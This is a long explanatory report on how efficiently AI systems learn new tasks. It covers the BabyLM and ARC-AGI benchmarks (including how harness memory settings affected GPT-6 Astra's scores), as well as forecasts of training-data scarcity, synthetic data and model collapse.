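Dreamer 4, an agent that Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described in 2025, used a world model to learn to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the game during training. It substantially outperformed earlier agents that had used 100 times as much data. In a separate test, it learned most of the ability to predict what an action would do from recordings of the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of those hours, because it had learned how the game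 behaves from the rest of the video.

Dreamer 4 is a good example of how background knowledge makes new things easier to learn, which is what Patel finds missing in language models. But a world model for one game is much easier to learn than one for office work or scientific research. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated a world model as broad as the range of tasks language models handle. Its author expects developers to build one with familiar methods, though with more computation.

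### Training on a child's supply of words

Researchers can control for breadth by training models on as few words as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words in its Strict track and 10 million in its Strict-Small track. The standard 100-million-word collection contains 29 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million from other dialogue.

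One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in one point of grammar, and the model is marked right if it gives the correct one the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and their combined judgment scores 96%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model they reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

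That is a strong result for such small collections. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning models in the first challenge even beat Llama 2, a Meta model trained on vastly more text, on the challenge's own tests. But BLiMP only requires models to choose between two sentences. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that even the most impressive entries failed to produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by age two. Bazin and colleagues also found that models did much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions.

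The early rules limited the size of the collection but let a model read it any number of times. In 2025 the organisers capped total reading at a billion words, or 100 million in Strict-Small, which usually allows ten passes through the collection. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed progress under the cap. In Strict-Small, the best new entry averaged 58.3 on the language tasks, against 57.3 for the best version of GPT-BERT retrained under the same rules. In Strict, the best new entry averaged 58.4, below GPT-BERT's 63.0.

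The 2026 challenge kept the cap and added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75%, below the 86% from before the cap. Different teams and designs produced the two scores, so the cap may explain only part of the fall. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a highest Strict score of 59.54 on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge on which guessing would score about 50. In *Qwenfant* (2026), Edman and Fraser scored 11 points above the multilingual track's baseline by summarising and translating the English text, enlarging the model and having it read individual characters.

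Charpentier and colleagues considered replacing the tests that need extra training with plain prompts, which would have taken less compute, but concluded that in-context learning does not emerge reliably from so little data. They cite earlier work in which the network components needed for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By Patel's count, that is 12 to 25 times the language a person gets by adulthood. Yet Frank notes that even a child who hears little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. The breadth of what models know can't explain this difference, because learning a new task quickly doesn't take encyclopedic knowledge.

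Results from the challenge also give little support to the idea that children need less data simply because they get better text. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Ordering the material from simple to complex has not consistently helped either. In 2025, the organisers allowed models to train by interacting with a larger teacher model, but this was less effective than ordinary pre-training on text.

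Adding images has not closed the gap so far. No entry in the 2024 image-and-text track beat the baselines, and neither did the only entry in 2025. Recordings of what a child sees and hears are closer to childhood experience than captioned web images are. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* tests whether models can learn words from such recordings, which bears more directly on how children connect words with objects. But Frank warned in 2023 that these datasets were still tiny and captured only sight and language. A model could therefore fail on them because the data leaves out parts of a child's experience or because the model learns poorly.

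### Video games in two hours

In some video games, machines have already matched human sample efficiency. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues described in 2024, trained on only 100,000 steps, or just under two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. But AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, needed about 18 years of recorded human games and then 13,300 years of play against itself, by the LessWrong essay's estimate.

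The agent learns a model of how the game responds, then uses it to search through promising moves before choosing one. It also goes back over old experience with its improved model to learn more from it. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference score is 1, its median score across 26 games was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. A few very high scores pulled up the mean, but the agent beat the human score in 15 of the games.

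This is a counterexample to the claim that neural networks always need more experience than people. The agent started without any human knowledge of ladders, keys or monsters, although it used extra computation on every step of play. Its large wins were mostly in fast games with frequent rewards. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player must know what to look for, it scored about 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a person.

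## Can current systems learn new problems from a few examples?

The Atari agents and BabyLM models started with random parameters. A chatbot has trained on trillions of tokens before it sees a new problem, so a fairer test is how many examples of that problem it needs. It can learn the task from examples in the prompt or reason at length before answering. Developers can also update its parameters during the test.

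### What each method costs, and what the model keeps

In-context learning uses the least compute of these methods. Pre-training teaches a network to predict later text from earlier text, so a few worked examples in the prompt can be enough for it to continue the pattern. Processing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters can process a 1,000-token puzzle with about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP.

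A reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps, in which it can generate a rule, check it against the examples and try another if the first fails. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes the same 8-billion-parameter model about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much as reading the puzzle.

The third method is test-time training, which changes the model's parameters. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT tried it in 2024 on puzzles that came with only a few examples. They made practice problems by hiding one example and asking the model to produce it from the others, made more by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, and trained the model on them. Their 8-billion-parameter model solved 53% of a public set of puzzles, and in some comparisons the training made a model up to six times as accurate. A hundred training passes over 1,000 tokens take about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, three times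 as many as the long reasoning above, and each puzzle needs its own adjusted parameters.

With the first two methods, the model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless someone saves the text. With test-time training, the developer could keep the new parameters but usually discards them, because changes that help with one puzzle can make the model worse at other things. The same parameters serve many skills, so training on a new task tends to overwrite old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is largely why continual learning, or adding skills over time without losing earlier ones, remains difficult. Developers can mix old data with new and train again, but that is far more expensive than a person learning something at work and remembering it the next day.

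Saved notes can partly substitute for updating a model's parameters, because they carry knowledge from one session to another and even between models. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of 25 unfamiliar puzzle games. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 out of 100 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. But because Gemini had instructions for the games, its score reflects the quality of the manuals rather than its own ability to discover rules.

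### Solving one ARC puzzle

Those games belong to ARC-AGI, a series of tests François Chollet began in 2019 to measure skill acquisition. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now runs the series. In the first two versions, each task consists of small coloured grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes two to six pairs of input and output grids per task, each grid at most 30 by 30 cells with up to ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns inputs into outputs, then apply it to a new input.

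In one public puzzle from version 1, the first input is a 3-by-3 grid of orange cells, except for the top-left and bottom-left corners, which are black. The output is a 9-by-9 grid.

The output has nine blocks, one for each cell of the input. The rule is to put a copy of the whole input in each block whose matching cell is coloured, and to leave the other blocks black. In this pair, the top-left and bottom-left cells of the input are black, so the blocks in those positions are black too. A solver might first guess a simpler rule, but this pair rules out two of them. If every cell grew to three times its width and height, the orange areas would have no black gaps. If the output were nine copies of the input, no block would be entirely black. The remaining pairs use different shapes and colours but follow the same rule. The solver gets two attempts at the new grid and has to get all 81 cells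 right.

Solving the problem requires no specialist knowledge, and the rule can be described in one sentence. The difficulty is inferring the rule from a handful of examples.

### From single rules to unfamiliar games

Version 1 mostly tests whether a solver can infer a single rule. In a 2024 study, LeGris and colleagues at New York University found that the average participant solved about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles.

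Puzzles in version 2, which ARC Prize released in 2025, combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. For example, a symbol in one corner might determine what happens to shapes elsewhere. In ARC Prize's testing, at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the average participant solved about 60% of the puzzles they tried.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example pairs with turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark tests whether a system can explore a game, model how it works, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

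The version 3 score depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions the player uses. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among people who completed it. At release, the scoring formula squared the ratio of the human baseline to the model's actions, so a model that needed twice as many actions as the baseline earned a quarter of the credit for that level. Version 3 therefore directly tests sample efficiency within a game, but it does not measure earlier training or how much the model computes between moves.

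ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person does not solve them all. About ten people tried each game, and the game qualified if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses official records of play to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. People lose points for leaving levels unfinished or taking more actions than the baseline.

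### How scores rose on the first two versions

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on version 1 of ARC-AGI in 2024. In December of that year, a preview of the company's o3 reasoning model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Models using in-context learning alone had made little progress on these puzzles in the five years since Chollet introduced them, and extra reasoning made a very large difference.

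Scores were low again on version 2, with o3 getting only about 3%. In the 2025 competition, the best of 1,455 teams reached 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 37.6% in November 2025 for about $2.20 per task. By July 2026, the newer Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Both scores are well above those of the average human participant, though people and models did not all take the same set of puzzles.

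Claude Opus 5 scored only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, though this was still a record. The best score when the test was released in March was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a review of 160 recorded attempts, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

| Model on version 3 | Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at release | Standard | 0.50% | – |
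| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 1.5% | over $10,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |

Test conditions differed among these models, even under the standard harness. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize changed the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information from one action to the next. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The runs of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September, also cost far more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's policy normally allows. The different prompt and larger budget might explain part of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, but it would be surprising if they explained most of it.

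### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It sends the model each game screen, passes the model's action back to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can use.

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found two problems with the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each turn from a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI then ran the public games with a setup that kept the earlier reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

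The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its official scores deliberately avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By the time it tested Astra, ARC Prize had decided to report results both with and without them. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which visible notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use its developer's own tools for managing memory, which for Astra meant preserving hidden reasoning between requests and using compaction.

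The standard result of 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, but the 99.9% result with the adapter is more useful for judging whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game. A human player remembers the plan between moves, and the adapter gives the model no instructions for any particular game. However, ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. This is reasonable, because such a system ought to manage its own notes.

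Memory appears to have mattered more than how much Astra reasoned before each move. With reasoning turned off, it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this was 34 points higher than its best score in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum. Unexpectedly, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness with reasoning off, but 17.5% with reasoning set to low. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model put more of its working into the notes that the harness preserved, but ARC Prize hasn't tested that explanation.

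With its memory intact and reasoning set to maximum, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

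Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, but it cost more. Its best runs cost an average of about $475 per game in the standard harness and $342 in the adapter, across the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game plus $5 for each one they completed. Most of that payment was for their time, while electricity equal to the energy a person's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

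Other developers have built harnesses that give the model more help. Strands Agents claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with its harness, compared with 30.2% on the official test. ARC Prize has not verified the result. The first milestone prize for open-source entries went to a small language model that played by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). These systems can be useful, but their results reflect both what the model can learn and what its designers and tools contribute.

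### What very small models learned from ARC puzzles

Several small networks trained only on ARC puzzles have done surprisingly well, which suggests that ARC scores don't depend mainly on the broad knowledge a model gains from internet text.

The start-up Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in 2025. The model had 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them. Sapient reported a score of 40.3% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested the model on hidden puzzles and measured 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

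The design consisted of two connected networks, one updating more slowly than the other, and its makers credited this hierarchy for the results. ARC Prize's researchers replaced it with an ordinary transformer of similar size and came within about five points of the original score. A loop that repeatedly fed the model's draft answer back in for improvement helped much more. A version trained only on the example pairs from the puzzles it would later face scored 31%, compared with 41% for the version that also trained on other puzzles. So most of the performance came from practising on the examples of the test puzzles themselves rather than from general skills learned elsewhere.

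This training did not reveal the answers, because the final grids remained hidden. But the model had to train on each new puzzle's examples before it could solve the puzzle.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, kept the loop and removed most of the rest. Her Tiny Recursive Model had two layers and 7 million parameters, and she reported accuracy of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. A later analysis, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that accuracy fell to zero when each puzzle's identifier was replaced with a blank or random one, because the model had tied the rules it learned to individual identifiers. About 11 percentage points of its accuracy came from voting among its answers to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle.

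CompressARC went further and used no prior training. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu trained a network of about 76,000 parameters from scratch on each puzzle. The training searched for the shortest description that could reproduce the examples, on the theory that a compact description would also capture the rule. The system took about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card and solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

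That is the best evidence among these models that a system can learn a rule from a few examples without practising on similar puzzles. But its designers built the network so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours would not make the problem any harder, and Chollet's definition of intelligence would count this built-in knowledge against it.

A newer model has scored higher, but it's still unclear where its ability comes from. In September 2026, Cognizant described a 75-million-parameter transformer that trained only on ARC data and solved about 76% of the public puzzles in version 1. Training and answering took a little over four hours on one processor. The designers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids, which language models have to infer from a line of text. On version 2, the model scored only about 17%, and combining eight such models raised that to 22%. ARC Prize warns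 that the public puzzles in version 1 are easier than the hidden ones, so the 76% isn't directly comparable with the scores of frontier models.

These projects show that a good score on version 1 does not require frontier-scale training. They are weaker evidence that small models can learn new problems in general. The gains depended on a narrow puzzle format, knowledge the designers built in, and a separate round of training for new tasks. The steep drop on version 2 suggests that the skills did not transfer far.

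### Fast learners or well-practised ones?

High scores could mean that frontier models now learn new tasks quickly, or that developers have trained them on many similar ones. Hidden test sets prevent models from memorising the answers, but a company can still generate thousands of puzzles or games in the same style and train on those. The winners of the 2025 competition did this openly, using synthetic puzzles as well as test-time training.

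Larger models show signs of familiarity with the format too. The ARC files represent colours as digits. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC. Its training data evidently included ARC material. The fact that 3 means green wouldn't solve a puzzle, but training data that included the colour code probably included many of the usual rules as well.

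Correct answers can also come from the wrong rule. In 2025, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rules they had used on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles grouped by concept. The best models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text. But their rules relied on superficial features instead of the intended idea more often than people's rules did, so accuracy alone overstated how much the models had understood.

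This explanation is less plausible for Version 3, because a player has to find out how each game works by acting in it. Astra's notes show evidence that it did this. In one game, it recorded the length of each moving part, which button changed it, and the order in which to press the buttons. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra began a maze game with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting how guards would move. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Astra could not have got these details from memorised solutions to other games.

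Practice on similar games could still have taught Astra how to approach a new one. A model might learn from thousands of puzzle games to press each button once, look for objects that block movement, and keep a table of what every action does. It would then learn a new game in very few actions, but only if the game belonged to a familiar family. People who play video games benefit from practice in the same way. So both explanations can be true, and the argument about efficiency depends on how much practice a model needs before it can quickly learn a new kind of task.

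ARC Prize checks for overfitting, in which a model does well on familiar test items but worse on unfamiliar ones, by comparing public and hidden scores. It considers the public games in version 3 harder than the hidden ones, so it expects lower scores on them. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the official leaderboard (7.8%), which uses hidden games. This may mean the model was exposed to the public games. However, there are only 25 public games, and the 5.5-point gap is well within the 15 points that ARC Prize treats as good agreement.

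Evidence from outside the series is encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The exact challenge was new, but the game is a sequel to one that players have discussed online for years. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The article describes improvement even on tasks the model was not explicitly trained for. That would be good evidence of transfer if Anthropic documented how similar its other training was to those tasks.

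A better experiment would train models on known collections of games, then test them on games whose rules fall outside those collections. Researchers could vary how many families of games each model practised on and count the actions it needed in a new family. If practising on a few families made a model quick at most others, it would have learned something general about how to learn. If every new family required its own large collection of practice games, critics of current methods would have a much stronger case.

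The next version of ARC-AGI could provide a cheaper test if ARC Prize tries it on models whose training ended before anyone knew the format. The weak early scores on version 3 may have reflected a failure to handle new tasks, the harness's discarding of the models' reasoning, or both. Running the test from the first day with one harness that keeps the reasoning and one that discards it would separate those two causes. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent, and notes that games with fixed rules and definite goals are much simpler than the real world.

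Version 3 also doesn't test whether a model keeps what it learns. Each game starts afresh, so a model could score 99.9% without retaining anything it learned. To test continual learning, researchers would need to give a model a long series of related games, remove its notes from time to time, and measure whether it still got better at new games without getting worse at old ones.

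## Will developers run out of useful training data?

Pre-training still depends mainly on text that people wrote, and the supply of that text grows slowly. The best-known forecast of a shortage comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that a single training run will use all the public human text worth training on some time between 2026 and 2032, a period that is now starting.

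### How much public text there is

The estimate starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. The researchers put Google's index at about 250 billion pages. Samples from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, suggested that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At about four bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. When the researchers allowed for the uncertainty in each figure, their median estimate was 510 trillion.

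As a check, they estimated how much text internet users write each year and added up the yearly amounts. This gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach.

| Stock, before any correction | Median estimate, in trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
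| Images | 300 | – |
| Video | 1,350 | – |

Two corrections turn the figure for the indexed web into an estimate of useful text. First, much of the web is junk. Filtering experiments suggested that, after removing duplicates, developers could use only 10% to 40% of the text without hurting performance much. Second, a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes, so the researchers counted each good token as about three to five tokens. The corrections nearly cancel. For example, keeping a fifth of the text and counting it four times leaves 80% of the original figure.

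Epoch AI's summary gives a central estimate of 300 trillion "effective" tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If each token counts four times, that is only about 75 trillion different tokens.

### When one model would use it all

In 2024, the largest datasets with published sizes held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and datasets had historically grown 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. The researchers expected the web to grow by no more than 10% a year. They combined the trend in dataset size with a projection based on how much compute developers could afford, and got a median date of 2028 for developers running out of data.

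The date comes sooner if developers keep training small, cheap models on extra text. If a developer uses k times the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the rule C ≈ 6ND implies that a compute budget C is enough to train on D = √(20kC/6) tokens. Multiplying the ratio by five increases the text needed by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which is roughly one year's growth, and moves the date to 2027. Multiplying it by 100 increases the text tenfold and moves the date to 2025. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about ten times the compute-optimal ratio. Larger multiples are too expensive near the frontier, so developers mostly use them for small models.

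Using up the text would not stop progress immediately. Epoch AI calculated that developers limited to 300 trillion tokens could still improve their models by making them larger, gaining as much as they would from up to 100 times more compute with unlimited text. After that, the gains would level off.

In an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, the researchers wrongly expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. They had assumed that about half of it had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better, which raised their estimate of the usable text fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by a further factor of two to five. Both increases came from learning how to use existing text better, and this could happen again.

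### Has the shortage arrived?

The published figures roughly fit the forecast up to 2025. In Epoch AI's list of dataset sizes, the largest figure for early 2024 is Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. A year later, Llama 4 used 30 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion, 2.4 times Llama 3's total. If all 36 trillion tokens were web text with no repeats, Qwen3 would have used about half the good text on the indexed web. But other large models from mid-2025 used much less, such as Kimi K2 with 16 trillion tokens and GLM 4.5 with 23 trillion. The list gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model released the same day, so the larger figure is doubtful.

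It is harder to tell what has happened since, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their datasets, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

Some prominent people in AI think developers have already reached the limit. In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS research conference that the field had reached "peak data". He compared data to a fossil fuel that developers had used up, because "we have but one internet", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, also claimed that training had exhausted human knowledge, as TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports.

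Neither man gave a measurement in these reports. But Sutskever's main point, that compute is growing much faster than the supply of text, is compatible with Epoch AI's later date. A developer could have collected nearly all the good text by 2024 and still gain from training on it repeatedly.

Developers may also be unable to use text that exists. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (Jones, 2024) described a July 2024 study that found a sharp increase in the number of data providers blocking particular web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Blocking doesn't delete copies that AI companies already hold, so it mainly limits new companies and new material. Some publishers sell access instead. For example, the New York Times agreed in May 2025 to let Amazon train on its content.

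New web pages are also a worse source of human writing than old ones. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the company Graphite, which found that AI had generated over half of newly published online content since January 2025.

### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

A token count does not show whether a model can learn what it still needs from the text. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes between shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage.

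When a developer's dataset is too small, it needs more of the same kind of data, such as more Wikipedia articles. When the data's quality is too low, the developer needs better examples of skills the data already covers, such as expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. When the coverage is too narrow, the developer needs examples of skills or knowledge missing from the data. For instance, the web contains many finished financial spreadsheets but few recordings of an analyst building one.

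A developer can solve one data shortage and still face another. For example, a model would not learn to operate factory machinery from another trillion tokens of news articles, but a few thousand good recordings of the work might help a lot.

Chinese text may be an example of poor coverage. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that Beijing has a 2028 plan to build national datasets for AI. If the same share applied to Epoch AI's token count, the indexed web would hold about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering, less than a fifth of Qwen3's training data. A model can learn mathematics from English text and use it in Chinese, but it can't learn Chinese law or local history that way if nobody has written about them in English.

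Better training data can partly make up for having less of it. Stanford HAI's report gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, whose developers concentrated on removing duplicates and choosing better text. The report describes its results on several tests as comparable to those of Grok 4, a model almost 90 times as large. That description is generous, because OLMo 3 made three times as many mistakes as Grok 4 on AIME 2025, a mathematics exam. The report's chart shows scores of 78.1% for OLMo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4.

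Forethought thinks limits on the quantity and quality of training data have already reduced the gains from larger pre-training runs, and that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text. It says overall progress kept up because of newer techniques, including RL, which lets developers use compute to make training data.

### How synthetic data can make models worse

Models could easily generate enough synthetic text to make up for a shortage of human writing. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained on other models' writing can lose knowledge contained in the original human text. When this happens over repeated rounds of training, researchers call it model collapse.

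Training models on text written by earlier models can erase rare subjects, even if every model is excellent. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's training documents mentions a certain rare disease, and the model mentions it at exactly the same rate. If the model writes 10,000 documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. The successor then never learns about it and can't pass it on. If each new model writes 10,000 documents for the next, the chance that the disease has disappeared reaches 73% after five rounds. Common subjects survive, so the text becomes more uniform. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors learn.

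Shumailov and colleagues, who formalised the idea in 2023, found that models trained repeatedly on generated text drifted away from the original data within a few generations and began to produce nonsense. Dohmatob and colleagues later found that even one round of training on synthetic text could make a model much worse at predicting real text. In another of their experiments, a small version of GPT-2 trained on simple stories showed signs of collapse when only 1% of the training data was synthetic.

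These experiments are a poor guide to what developers do. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theory behind them uses much simpler models and that the language experiments were small. Developers can also keep the original human documents in every round, so that the next model can still learn about the rare disease. Villalobos and colleagues list several studies in which mixing human and synthetic data reduced the damage.

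### What mixing real and synthetic text achieves

Kang and colleagues ran a much larger test, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. For most of the synthetic data, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages, either as clear prose in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. The same model also wrote new textbook chapters based on keywords from web pages.

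Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web pages. But models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the data budget was large. Textbooks alone gave notably worse results, and a mixture with one third textbooks beat web text alone only after about 20 billion tokens. Text generated by an 8-billion-parameter model was better than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but using a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement.

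*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) also found that a mixture worked best. Its models' scores on most question-answering tests peaked at about 75 billion synthetic tokens and then fell, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text.

Stanford HAI reports that mixtures of synthetic and real data can speed up training five- to tenfold, but don't surpass real data in final performance. Kang and colleagues are more optimistic, projecting that most mixtures would reach a lower loss than web text alone if parameters and data were unlimited. But that projection goes far beyond their 3-billion-parameter models, and estimates of this minimum loss can change greatly with the formula used. Stanford HAI's conclusion is therefore safer for now.

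The speed-up may also be smaller for a frontier developer. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text. Rewriting a messy page also cleans it, so a company that already filters its data carefully has less to gain. In their tests with a fixed amount of text, synthetic data also seemed less useful as models got larger.

### Can generated text contain anything new?

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), language researcher Anna Rogers argues that synthetic data can improve the form of training text but not its content. In her example, a model can generate extra summaries to teach another model how to summarise, but the facts in them have to keep coming from people.

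Kang's results fit this argument fairly well. Rewriting, which preserved what people had written, usually helped, while textbooks written from scratch were less reliable. Still, a model can sometimes work out something that no document states. If one page gives a bridge's weight limit and another gives a lorry's weight, a generated document can explain that the lorry is too heavy to cross. Pre-training on the two pages separately might never teach a model to connect them.

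Rogers's argument is weakest where a computer can check the answer. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. A correct new proof adds content that no person has to supply. Rogers makes a similar exception for games, where she says information is free. But people still have to gather the facts about what happened at yesterday's council meeting or whether a new drug causes headaches, because a developer can't get them from a checker.

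### Paying for demonstrations and practice tasks

Developers can pay people to produce data that the web lacks, but ordinary text would be too expensive to buy this way in bulk. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers therefore buy expert work that is scarce and unusually informative.

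Forethought gives several examples of how companies are obtaining new training data. For Project Mercury, OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI, which once relied mostly on large numbers of ordinary online workers, has moved towards qualified experts. Mechanize, a start-up, turns real software into practice environments for RL. A model can make many attempts in each environment, whereas a demonstration shows only one.

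In 2024, Epoch AI noted that leading companies spent far less on data than on compute, and expected this to reverse if data became the main bottleneck. How much they would have to spend depends on how efficiently models learn. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their work for four months, which would give about 330 years of experience per occupation. At an assumed $100,000 per person per year, that would cost $33 million per occupation, or $33 billion for 1,000 occupations, which AI companies could afford.

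But Forethought proposes this amount for a future system that learns at least as efficiently as people. If a model needed a million demonstrations that each took a working day, they would cost about $400 million per occupation, or $400 billion for 1,000 occupations. Developers could reduce the cost by recording people who are already doing the work for someone else, or by relying on skills that carry over between jobs, though Forethought considers the transfer of skills learned through RL still fairly limited.

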